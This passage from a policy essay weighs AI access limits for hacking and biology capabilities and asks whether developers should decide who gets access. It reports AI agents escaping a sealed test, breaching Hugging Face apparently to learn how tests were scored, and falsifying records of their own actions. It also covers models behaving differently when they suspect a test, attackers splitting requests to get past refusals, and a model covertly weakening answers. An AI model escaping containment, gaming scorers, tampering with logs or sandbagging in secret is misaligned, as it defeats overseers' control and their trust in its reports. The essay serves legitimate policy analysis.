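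But monitoring deters only people who expect to be identified. A thief who submits open-source code and asks the model to find a flaw looks like a maintainer, and the distillers who open thousands of fake accounts evidently think the risk of a ban is worth taking. The NCSC expects most threat groups, apart from the most capable states, to use or adapt commercial and open-source models. Saxe also wants monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response on closed models. He disagrees with the companies mainly about the default, because he would let customers in and expel the abusers, while Anthropic and OpenAI check customers before giving them the most dangerous abilities.

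Saxe also argues that the predicted crisis hasn't come. He says skilled teams could already break into any organisation they chose, and years of AI-written phishing have not transformed crime. He wrote this on 1 July 2026, shortly before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and five months before AISI reported that two general models had taken over its hardened test network. Help Net Security reported that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the AISI result a significant step up but cautioned that it doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Companies were also restricting their strongest hacking models during the calm months Saxe describes, so the calm doesn't show that the restrictions were unnecessary.

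He is more convincing about how most attacks work. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's latest annual review began in one of four familiar ways: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or weaknesses in remote services. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, expects a possibly unprecedented rise in incidents because attackers can now find long-tolerated weaknesses at a far greater scale, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. An attacker doesn't need Mythos to find a server that nobody has updated for three years, and limiting access to the best model affects only attacks that a freely available model can't help with.

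### The comparison with encryption

Baloo compares access limits with the United States' export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s. She thinks those controls mainly delayed defenders. She also recalls a later effort to keep security tools off the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement. That effort required explaining to officials that studying software flaws is ordinary defensive work.

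She gives no evidence for the historical claim, but it is plausible because honest companies follow export rules and criminals ignore them. The same reasoning applies to AI access. A maintainer who applies may wait two days for approval or never get it, while a thief with a stolen account skips the application.

However, the two technologies differ in ways that weaken the comparison. Encryption protects whoever installs it and rarely makes anyone else's computer easier to break into, whereas a working exploit endangers everyone who hasn't yet installed the patch. A competent programmer could also write strong encryption from published mathematics, so the controls had little chance of keeping it from a determined adversary. But few organisations can train a frontier model, and while the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can withhold the capability. The history of encryption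 is therefore a good reason to weigh the harm to defenders, but it doesn't show that limits on AI would fail to slow attackers.

Baloo asks whether the total benefit to defence exceeds the advantage to offence, a test she takes from the US government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret for its own use. The test is similar to Anderljung and Hazell's comparison of the harm a restriction prevents with the value it destroys, and it allows limits where offence would gain more than defence.

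### How the capability spreads anyway

A limit on access to a closed model loses much of its effect when somebody publishes an open-weight model that is about as good. Developers can build such a model through their own research, or more quickly through distillation, in which they send a stronger model a very large number of questions and train a second model to produce similar answers. The answers show how the stronger model works through a problem, so the second model can learn methods that its developer would have taken much longer to discover.

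Several people suspect Chinese companies of doing this with American models. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, may be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai didn't respond to Axios. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, of distilling from Anthropic, The Decoder reported. These are allegations, and similar skill in two models is weak evidence that one was copied from the other.

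Distillers can learn only from the answers a model gives them. If a company blocks its public model from writing exploits, distillers can't collect exploits from it, though they can still collect ordinary programming work. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits this pattern. It performed well below the newest frontier models in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST.) According to TechInformed, K3 acquired some of the abilities that ExploitBench measures but didn't turn any of the 41 flaws into a complete exploit, whereas the best comparison models managed 20 on average. But full exploits are the hardest part of the test, and earlier closed models got stuck at the same stage, so K3 might have fallen short there even if it wasn't distilled.

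AISI has made the most careful public estimate of the delay. It tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The model did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, trailed by about five months on the short tasks. AISI concluded that the two models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

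The lag is less certain than the range suggests. AISI tested the models on only a few simulated networks, none with active defenders. It made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also compared GLM-5.2 with closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had measured. A developer that took four months to match Opus 4.6 might take much longer to match Mythos Preview. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 showed 21% of the abilities tested by ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview showed 57%.

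Other estimates are similar or slightly longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model, 6 to 7 months behind on hacking. In May, CAISI (2026) had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind across five domains combined.

If a lag of 4 to 7 months held for Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched it between August and November 2026. They appear to have come close on some tasks. The Geek's Russian-language news item *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks in two network-hacking tests by the company Vals, against 81% for a restricted OpenAI model. This evidence is second-hand, covers only two tests, and doesn't show whether the DeepSeek model can write the difficult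 exploits that set Mythos Preview apart.

Price matters as well as skill, because a cheap model lets an attacker try more targets. AISI estimates that one long attack in its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### What a delay buys

The value of a few months depends on how fast defenders repair flaws. If they repair 15% of the remaining flaws each month, about 52% are left after 4 months and 32% after 7. The next table varies the repair rate. Its first row is close to the pace of open-source repairs since May.

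| Repaired each month | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months | Time to repair half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 89% | 81% | 23 months |
| 15% | 52% | 32% | 4 months |
| 30% | 24% | 8% | 2 months |

If defenders fix 3% of the remaining flaws each month, extending a delay from four months to seven lets them fix only another 8% of the original flaws. At 15% a month, they fix another 20%. Fewer flaws remain after four months at 30% than after seven months at 15%, so doubling the repair rate can help more than a longer delay.

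Even these figures understate the risk to defenders, because an attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose a company's network has ten flaws, any of which would let an attacker in. If each has a 32% chance of still being open after seven months, the chance that at least one is open is about 98%. At a monthly repair rate of 30%, it is still about 58%. A head start fully protects the company only if it repairs all ten flaws, or if it has other defences that stop an intruder who gets through one of them.

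The calculation assumes that the limit doesn't affect the repair rate. Saxe and Baloo dispute this, and the same calculation can include their objection. One unit of harm is what attackers would do in a month if they all had the model and every flaw were unrepaired. Without a limit, and with repairs at 15% a month, the total harm until the flaws run out is 6.7 units. Now suppose a limit lasts seven months, after which everyone gets the model and repairs continue at 15%.

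| Repair rate during the limit | Total harm if the limit stops all attacks | Total harm if it stops half |
|---|---|---|
| 15% a month | 2.1 units | 4.4 units |
| 5% a month | 4.7 units | 7.7 units |
| None | 6.7 units | 10.2 units |

If the limit doesn't slow repairs, it reduces harm even when half the attacks continue. If it cuts the repair rate to 5%, it has to stop at least two thirds of the attacks to do more good than harm. If repairs stop altogether, a limit that blocks every attack only delays the same harm by seven months, and one that lets some attacks through adds to it. The model is crude because it ignores new flaws, treats all flaws as equal and assumes that harm falls in proportion to the number left. But it reduces the dispute over whether attackers or defenders benefit more to two things that someone could measure, how much a limit slows repairs and how many attacks it stops.

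The evidence from 2026 is mixed for both attackers and defenders. Volunteer maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, so keeping Mythos Preview from them probably slowed their repairs very little. Companies with their own engineers fixed many flaws as soon as they had a convenient tool, so a strict limit could slow their repairs considerably. A limit stops few attacks that rely on old passwords and unpatched servers. It probably stops many more that require writing a new exploit for well-defended software, a task at which open-weight models were still far behind in July.

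That favours narrow limits over broad ones. If the public model finds flaws and writes patches but won't build exploits, defenders can still make most repairs, and attackers get no help from it with the hardest step. Anthropic moved in this direction when it allowed vulnerability searches in Fable 5.1. A maintainer who needs an exploit to prove that a flaw is urgent still loses something, but much less than if she had no access.

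### Biology

A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine may take years to develop and test. Manufacturers then have to produce it, and health workers have to give it to one person at a time. If a defence takes five years, a seven-month delay gives defenders about an eighth of the time they need, and they may not know which pathogen to prepare for.

A limit on biological help therefore prevents harm mainly while it lasts, by keeping the number of capable people small. It has to last much longer than a limit on hacking skill, and open-weight models make that difficult. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. But the test didn't measure whether the answers were correct, and the physical work remains a serious obstacle for a novice. AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months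 covers only hacking, so it doesn't apply to biology.

Access limits also harm legitimate research less in biology, because honest scientists seldom need the most hazardous details. A developer can withhold those details from almost everyone and lose little useful research, as long as it doesn't also block ordinary virology. Even a delay too short to develop new vaccines or medicines can be long enough to set up defences that could be in place sooner, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

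### Who pays for the delay

Large companies can cope with a restriction more easily than small ones because they have security staff, can pay outside specialists and are more likely to pass the checks for vetted access. A small firm or a town council might have used the same model to make up for the experts it can't afford. Baloo warns that restricting access can widen the gap between organisations that can defend themselves and those that can't. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, made a related prediction in October 2025 that AI would leave part of the economy better defended while a "whole swathe" went through a painful correction, according to The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*.

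Organisations outside a programme like Glasswing still benefit when a partner repairs software they use. But they can't use the restricted model to look for flaws in their own systems, and they might not install the partner's patches promptly. When the access limit ends or an open-weight model catches up, they face better-equipped attackers after months of having only weaker tools to prepare with.

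Dropping the limit would shift the burden to other people. A patient whose operation is cancelled after hackers break into a hospital's systems had no say in which models a company sells, and gets no share of the revenue. A developer that keeps a limit in place can reduce the burden it puts on others by paying for repairs. Anthropic has begun to support Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project, in helping maintainers process bug reports. Nearly 4,500 reported flaws were still unpatched in November, so paying engineers to fix them would probably help those projects more than giving their maintainers another tool for finding flaws.

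## Does the developer understand misuse best, and should it therefore decide?

For now AI companies control access to the dangerous capabilities in their models, because they hold the weights. A company that wanted a better reason than possession could say that it knows the model best. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Getting the most out of a model takes skill in elicitation.
2. Misuse draws on the same capability as honest use.
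3. So whoever elicits best understands misuse best.
4. Whoever understands misuse best should decide who gets access.

This numbered version is a reconstruction of the argument. Anthropic comes close to step 3 in a report on its recent investigations, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), where it predicts that AI providers will keep gaining a view of real-world use that even governments lack. Step 4, unlike the others, concerns the right to decide, so a person could accept the first three steps and still reject it. The argument also assumes that the developer is best at eliciting the model's capabilities.

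### What a developer can see

A developer can run its model with the safeguards off, which few others can do. It also has the training records and employs people to test the model. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company reviewed one of its training runs and found that complex forms of cheating had become more common as the run went on. An outsider with only the finished model couldn't have searched the training run for the cause.

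A company that sells access to a model also sees what its customers ask for. In one study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared their activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and concluded that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. Nobody outside the company could have assembled this sample, but Anthropic chose the accounts for which it had enough detail, so they may not be typical.

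Step 2 holds up well for software. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) also says that attackers are using the capabilities that help defenders find flaws. Most hacking skill also seems to come with general programming skill.

The best public example of what a provider can learn is the case of a group in northern Yemen. According to Anthropic, the group used Claude Code to write guidance software for a rocket and also worked on two missile programmes. It ran several copies of Claude at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many requests but not all, partly because the group hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions. The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude to help work out why.

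A satellite might have photographed the launch, and investigators might later have recovered pieces of the rocket. Governments and United Nations panels have traditionally used such evidence to uncover weapons programmes. But only the provider could see which software problem the engineers blamed for the failure, or connect sessions that looked harmless individually. This knowledge of misuse partly supports step 3.

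The same case shows the limits of that knowledge. Anthropic says it could see little of the wider weapons programme and has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. The group still had access to Claude when it came back after the test, so whatever Anthropic knew by then had not stopped the launch. The group had also built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude, which Anthropic can't ban anyone from using. Outsiders have to trust Anthropic's whole account because it has not published the conversations.

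### Where skill at elicitation stops helping

Step 1 was more convincing when models needed expert handling. Anthropic now reports that sophisticated attacks no longer require skilled attackers. Anyone can download software that organises a model's work on an attack, and some criminals give the model a stolen password and a general goal without understanding the network they have entered. If amateurs can draw out most of a model's capability, the developer's skill at elicitation gives it less of an advantage in understanding what they will do.

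Attackers can also be better than the developer at eliciting the one thing they want from a model. Anthropic describes a laboratory that tried to extract Claude's hidden reasoning to train its own model. The laboratory sent more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but it used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group, but the group had more success after it broke the work into small web-development tasks. Anthropic learned about both methods by watching the attackers use them.

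Some misuse requires no special skill from the model or the user. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to find intermediaries, write to suppliers and prepare tenders for goods with both military and civilian uses, such as magnetometers. Anthropic calls such cases particularly hard to identify because each request looks mundane. An expert at getting the best performance out of a model is no better than a customs officer at recognising this scheme, and probably knows less about how people evade sanctions.

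The formula for threat makes the gap in step 3 easier to see. Elicitation measures how likely an attack is to succeed with the model. Forecasting harm also requires knowing how likely the attack is to succeed without the model, who will try it, and how much damage they would do.

| What a forecast of harm requires | What the developer can learn | Who often knows more |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with the model | Test results with safeguards off | Few outsiders |
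| Chance of success without it | Results from comparison groups, if it runs them | Security firms, laboratory biologists |
| Who will try, and why | Requests to its own models | Intelligence agencies, police |
| Which targets are weak | Whatever its users mention | Hospitals, power companies, network operators |
| How far the harm would spread | Published research, expert advice | Epidemiologists, operators of the systems affected |

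Knowing the first row precisely doesn't help much if the other rows are guesses. In the opening example of a thousand anonymous customers, the model raised the chance of a successful break-in from 5% to 25%, ten people a year tried, and each success cost $2 million. Suppose the developer is certain of the 25% but unsure whether 3 or 30 people will try, whether they would have succeeded 2% or 15% of the time without the model, and whether a break-in costs $500,000 or $5 million. The added harm could then be anywhere from $150,000 to $34.5 million a year. Suppose an outsider knows those three figures but knows only that the chance of success with the model is between 20% and 30%. The outsider's range is $3 million to $5 million. These numbers are invented, and a developer could hire people to narrow its range, but it would then be relying on their knowledge of crime and hospitals, not on its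 own skill with the model.

Intent is the hardest part of misuse to learn from logs. Anthropic found several scientists using Claude for research that could lead to either medicines or weapons. In one case, a researcher who was redesigning toxins for a national programme told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. That might indicate a weapons programme or ordinary secrecy about unpublished work. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and it concedes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in such technical fields. When it checked 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

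Sometimes the user doesn't know the purpose either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Even a complete record of their questions would have contained honest but mistaken explanations. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who defected to the United States in 1992, knew what the work was for because his superiors had told him.

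The logs also have gaps. Some customers have an arrangement under which Anthropic doesn't retain their data, and one platform used it to hide requests that virologists sent from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform's operator used other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts it could find, but the operator was back within days. Elsewhere, attackers used access keys stolen from paying customers, so their requests appeared to come from those customers. A Chinese researcher building software to plan attacks on air defences ran a second model on an internal network, where no provider could monitor it.

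Other organisations can fill some of these gaps. Anthropic traced how a Russian espionage group used Claude to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it, and Microsoft had already published an account in July 2026 of how the same attacks reached victims through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage group. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel, a biosecurity director there, welcomed Anthropic's findings because public debate about AI risk has so little real-world evidence. The developer is therefore an important source of evidence about misuse, but other organisations hold some of that evidence too.

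### The Hugging Face incident

If a developer understands anything better than outsiders do, it should be how its own model behaves in its own test. OpenAI's July incident involved no outside attacker, foreign government or deceptive customer, so it is a hard test of what should be the strongest part of the argument.

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software. It intended to keep each agent, a copy of a model working through a task on its own, in a sealed environment, away from the internet and the other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated this environment. It ran the test without the safeguards it applies to its products and without the monitors it used to read many models' reasoning during training. The agents got out through flaws in a service meant only to let them install software.

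OpenAI had already seen warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. When agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the security staff who responded closed one route and rebuilt the service. Their leaders didn't understand the significance of what the other team had seen, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised OpenAI's technical report as an admission that the company had missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

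Before the test began, OpenAI also had results showing that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, more than a fifth of them. Some of these may have had no solution. Agents that kept trying anyway took increasingly large risks, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another came from this group. OpenAI didn't foresee how persistent models would respond to tasks they couldn't solve.

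Hugging Face knew about the attack on its systems at least four days before OpenAI, which had the logs. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose it was. An alert at OpenAI led staff to investigate on 19 July, and they made the connection with Hugging Face the next day.

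OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them later joined the attack. OpenAI says a primary cause was that the agents were searching for answers online. The outside team concluded that the attack on Hugging Face itself seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better wouldn't stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer.

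The team also found that agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the team evaluated contained some falsification, all small in scale. A developer's claim to understand its models depends heavily on such records, so even a small rate of tampering is a reason to have more than one source of evidence.

OpenAI could have done better with what it had. It estimates that its current monitors, which it has improved since the incident, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems. If that estimate is roughly right, the developer was the only party that could have prevented the attack at its source, and it had the means to do so. But it had not switched the monitors on for this test.

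### Models that suspect a test

Testing gives less information if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers worried about this well before the current models. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic called Claude Sonnet 4.5 its most aligned model yet, meaning the one that best followed its developers' intentions. Apollo Research, an outside group that had tested the model, said it couldn't rule out that the low rate of deception was partly due to the model's awareness of being tested.

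The problem has grown since then. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Counting such remarks probably understates the problem. In its documentation for the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic notes that the model's awareness of being tested was significant and not always put into words.

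This makes one of Anthropic's most encouraging results hard to interpret. The company put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, most of which a model could solve only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Better training may explain the whole improvement, but some of it could come from a model holding back when it thinks someone is watching. A test score can't distinguish the two. Outside testers, including METR and AISI, examined the model before release and would have had the same problem.

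Developers do have other evidence that outsiders rarely get, such as the model's internal activity and records of everyday use inside the company. But a model's suspicion still reduces what the developer knows, and a developer that knows more than anyone else may still not know enough to release a dangerous model. Anthropic acknowledged this when it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" with the 5.1 models, because the year's incidents had made it less certain.

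### From knowing to deciding

Even if these doubts are unfounded and a developer does understand misuse better than anyone else, step 4 still needs a defence. The philosopher David Estlund, who wrote *Democratic Authority* (2008), calls the move from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better what to do. But he denies that this knowledge gives them authority, and asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

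In a reply to the economist Bryan Caplan in Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund discussed whether economists should get more votes. A reasonable citizen might suspect that economists share some bias, and Estlund doesn't need to show that the suspicion is true, only that it is reasonable. If it is, the fact that economists made a decision isn't enough to justify imposing it on everyone. The same could apply to an AI company, since a hospital that has to live with the consequences of a model's release can reasonably doubt the judgement of the company that earns money from it.

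A company could object that it isn't ruling anybody, only choosing customers for a product it owns, as a locksmith may refuse to sell lock picks to a stranger. The objection is serious because Estlund is writing about a state's power to coerce people. It works fairly well for a refusal to sell, but less well for a decision to sell, because much of the danger falls on people who never dealt with the company. It also bases the developer's right to decide on ownership instead of its understanding of misuse, so a badly informed developer would have the same right as a well-informed one.

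Knowledge also can't settle the whole decision. In the earlier example, one version of a product added $4 million of harm a year and gave honest users $10 million of value. Even if a developer knew both figures exactly, someone would still have to decide whether it is fair for hospitals and small businesses to bear the $4 million so that software companies can have the $10 million, and skill at getting exploits out of a model doesn't help with that.

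*Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority can be justified only as a remedy for other people's poor judgement, and only if obeying the expert doesn't leave them with very similar problems. Deferring to an AI developer is meant to help people who can't judge the risk of misuse themselves, but they would first have to judge which developer to trust, and the developers disagree. In spring 2026, OpenAI was planning wider access to hacking tools for defenders while Anthropic emphasised tighter control, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*. Both companies had unrestricted models, customer logs and expert staff, so a government that wanted to defer to expertise would still have had to decide which of them was right.

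### Interests on both sides

A developer that decides who can use its model also has a financial interest in that decision. Selling the model to more people brings in revenue, and a delay gives competitors time to catch up. OpenAI says its pause after the Hugging Face incident came at "significant cost" and delayed its research. The pause shows that a company can act against its immediate interest, though this one did so after a public embarrassment. It also shows how much a company can lose by being cautious, which is a reason not to leave every such decision to the company that bears the loss.

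A company can also profit from alarm, because describing its model as dangerous advertises the model's power to customers and investors. After Anthropic reported on the biological misuse of its models, The National (2026) quoted one X user who complained that Anthropic was making claims nobody could verify and that the media repeated them without asking questions. Binoy Kampmark, a lecturer at RMIT University in Melbourne, accused Anthropic in Scoop's *Putting The Calamity Makers In Charge* of manufacturing both the danger (Mythos Preview) and the cure (its programme for selected defenders).

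Kampmark also mocks Anthropic for calling Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true, because a more capable model can misbehave less often and still do more damage when it does. The complaint about verification is stronger, but it applies more to some cases than others. For several hacking cases, Anthropic published web domains, network addresses or other traces that security firms can check. For the biological cases, it withheld the institutions, the countries and most of the agents involved, because identifying the scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm. That is a decent reason, but without those details biologists cannot check whether the research was as worrying as Anthropic thought.

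A company can act on both interests, exaggerating a model's power when it announces the model and the strength of the safeguards when it puts the model on sale. Both exaggerations favour the company, and a reader who assumes that Anthropic or OpenAI always overstates the danger will miss the second. A company's interest in a claim doesn't prove the claim false, but it means someone without that interest should be able to check it.

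### A comparison with Boeing

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of letting the best-informed company approve its own product. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed Boeing employees to approve parts of the plane's design on its behalf, partly because they knew the aircraft so well. During development, Boeing increased the power of an automatic system that pushed the plane's nose down. The FAA officials who set pilots' training requirements didn't learn of this change before the first of two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. In each crash, faulty readings from a single sensor had set off the system.

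The comparison fits in one important way. Some people at Boeing had the knowledge, but commercial pressure was strong and the knowledge didn't reach the people who needed it. Similarly, an OpenAI team had seen the agents' messages in May, but the leaders of the July response didn't grasp what the messages meant. A company's expertise is divided among people with different jobs, so "the developer knows" may only mean that some employee does.

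The Boeing comparison fits less well in other ways. The FAA had legal authority over aircraft, chose to delegate part of it and could take it back. AI companies decide who may use their models, though no one gave them that power. An aircraft's designers also understand most of what can make it crash, whereas misuse depends on attackers who adapt to defences. In that respect, the case for letting the developer decide is weaker for AI than for Boeing. But the FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer, so the crashes are evidence against poorly supervised delegation more than against delegation itself.

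### Would outsiders decide any better?

A defender of the developer can accept most of this and still doubt that outsiders would do better, since they may be slow. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that success on a set of hacking challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. An official who had studied GPT-5 carefully would have been badly out of date three months later. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation of a serious incident could take weeks or months, though narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner.

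Outsiders may also know less than the developer. The team that examined the Hugging Face incident spent six days at OpenAI. It had about 1,300 very long records to study and relied heavily on AI agents that it described as often unreliable. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's earlier training incidents or planned repairs, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account.

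Outsiders are not always more impartial than the developer, either. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models to run its experiments. Wijk and colleagues are unusually frank that METR depends on good relations with companies. They write that they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgements about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator who needs the company's permission to come back is not fully independent of it. Governments and security firms also have their own interests, including using or selling the same capabilities.

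This reply is right about speed. When an attack is under way, nobody outside the developer can find the account and cut it off within minutes. The points about knowledge and independence are weaker, because the developer is partly responsible for outsiders lacking both. The outside team understood more after OpenAI invited it back twice and gave it more complete records. An investigator with a legal right to see the evidence would have less reason to worry about being invited back. It would be circular for a company to withhold the information outsiders need and then argue that they know too little to decide.

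The reply also compares the developer with one outsider at a time, as though a single party had to do everything. The knowledge in the table above is spread across several parties, and any of them can make mistakes. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could each contribute to an attack. Whoever decides will need evidence from the developer and from others.

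### What the knowledge does justify

A developer's knowledge is a better basis for duties than for an exclusive right to decide. If only the developer can run the model without safeguards, it has a duty to test it that way before release and to monitor those tests at least as closely as it monitors customers. OpenAI has moved in this direction since July by requiring monitors to read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in a test or in trial-and-error training. It would also help to involve people who know the systems that might be attacked. A power company's engineer may spot a dangerous result that a specialist in language models would record as an ordinary success.

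The next duty is to tell others what the tests show. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a coordinator inside the US government. Developers and independent researchers would report dangerous new capabilities to the coordinator, which would pass noteworthy reports to the agencies and companies that can prepare defences. Some of this reporting could be compulsory. This would give defenders time to act without requiring them to accept the developer's judgement about what to do.

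The proposal concentrates on what models can do, so it would need to be extended to cover what people are doing with them. Anthropic already shares much of this information with authorities and other companies, but it chooses what to share and when. A rule could require prompt reports of the most serious cases, such as a weapons group testing hardware, and limit how much of innocent customers' data those reports may include. Most of the 35 research efforts Anthropic found were ordinary science, and those researchers shouldn't become suspects for asking a chatbot about proteins.

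In an emergency, the developer has a good claim to act first and explain later. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. No outside body could act that quickly. A mistaken pause of a few hours usually does little damage, but a mistaken release of a model's weights can't be undone. A developer's knowledge is therefore a stronger reason to give it the power to stop a model than the power to release one.

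Even a power to cut off access can do harm if it has no time limit. A developer that cuts off a hospital's security team in the middle of an attack may help the attacker, and a long suspension leaves maintainers without a tool they depend on. The developer should be able to cut off access immediately, but it should then give its evidence to someone who can order it to restore the service.

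## What power does a developer gain by controlling access?

If a developer can't remove a capability from its model and restricts access instead, the developer and the customers it approves still have that capability. The formula for threat adds up harm over everyone who can use the model, so it includes the company's own executives and staff. The concern extends beyond misuse, because a company can obey every law and still make decisions that other people have to live with and can't challenge.

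### Protecting some people first

In April 2026, Anthropic chose the first organisations to get Mythos Preview. Nine days after the launch, *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (Krishnan, 2026) pointed out that the US government had announced no way for a town's water authority or a regional hospital network to get the same kind of scanning. Until Anthropic added water and healthcare providers in June, their access depended on the company's view of whose software mattered most.

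Anthropic's choice of launch partners was defensible, because hospitals use software from Microsoft and other partners and benefit when those companies fix it. Krishnan adds that most water utilities and hospital networks couldn't afford the staff to act quickly on the flaws the model would find. But a hospital that disagreed with the choice had nobody to appeal to, and Anthropic didn't owe it an explanation.

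Anthropic also learned of many flaws before the people who run the affected software. By April, according to Krishnan, Mythos Preview had found thousands, and fewer than 1% had a patch. Most of the flaws reported to open-source maintainers were still unrepaired in November. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has used this knowledge except for repairs, but it decides whom to tell and when. A thief who copied its list of unpatched flaws could attack those systems without access to the model. Krishnan recalls that in 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Other attackers used them to build WannaCry and NotPetya, which shut down hospitals, crippled shipping companies and caused about $10 billion in damage.

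### The hidden limits in Fable 5

A developer can also set terms that hold back its rivals. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed in one paragraph of the 319-page system card that the model would give deliberately weakened answers to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original wording. Fable would not refuse these requests or pass them to an older model, and Anthropic would not tell users that their answers had been weakened. The methods included altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity and light fine-tuning. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

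Some later accounts misidentify the users affected by the hidden limits. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* describes them as people Anthropic suspected of trying to replicate its technology. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) likewise calls the hidden limits a safeguard against distillation. According to the original wording, the limits on distillation were visible from the start, and the hidden ones applied to people building their own frontier models. A distiller takes something from Anthropic, while a researcher who asks how to train a large model more efficiently may only be working in the same field.

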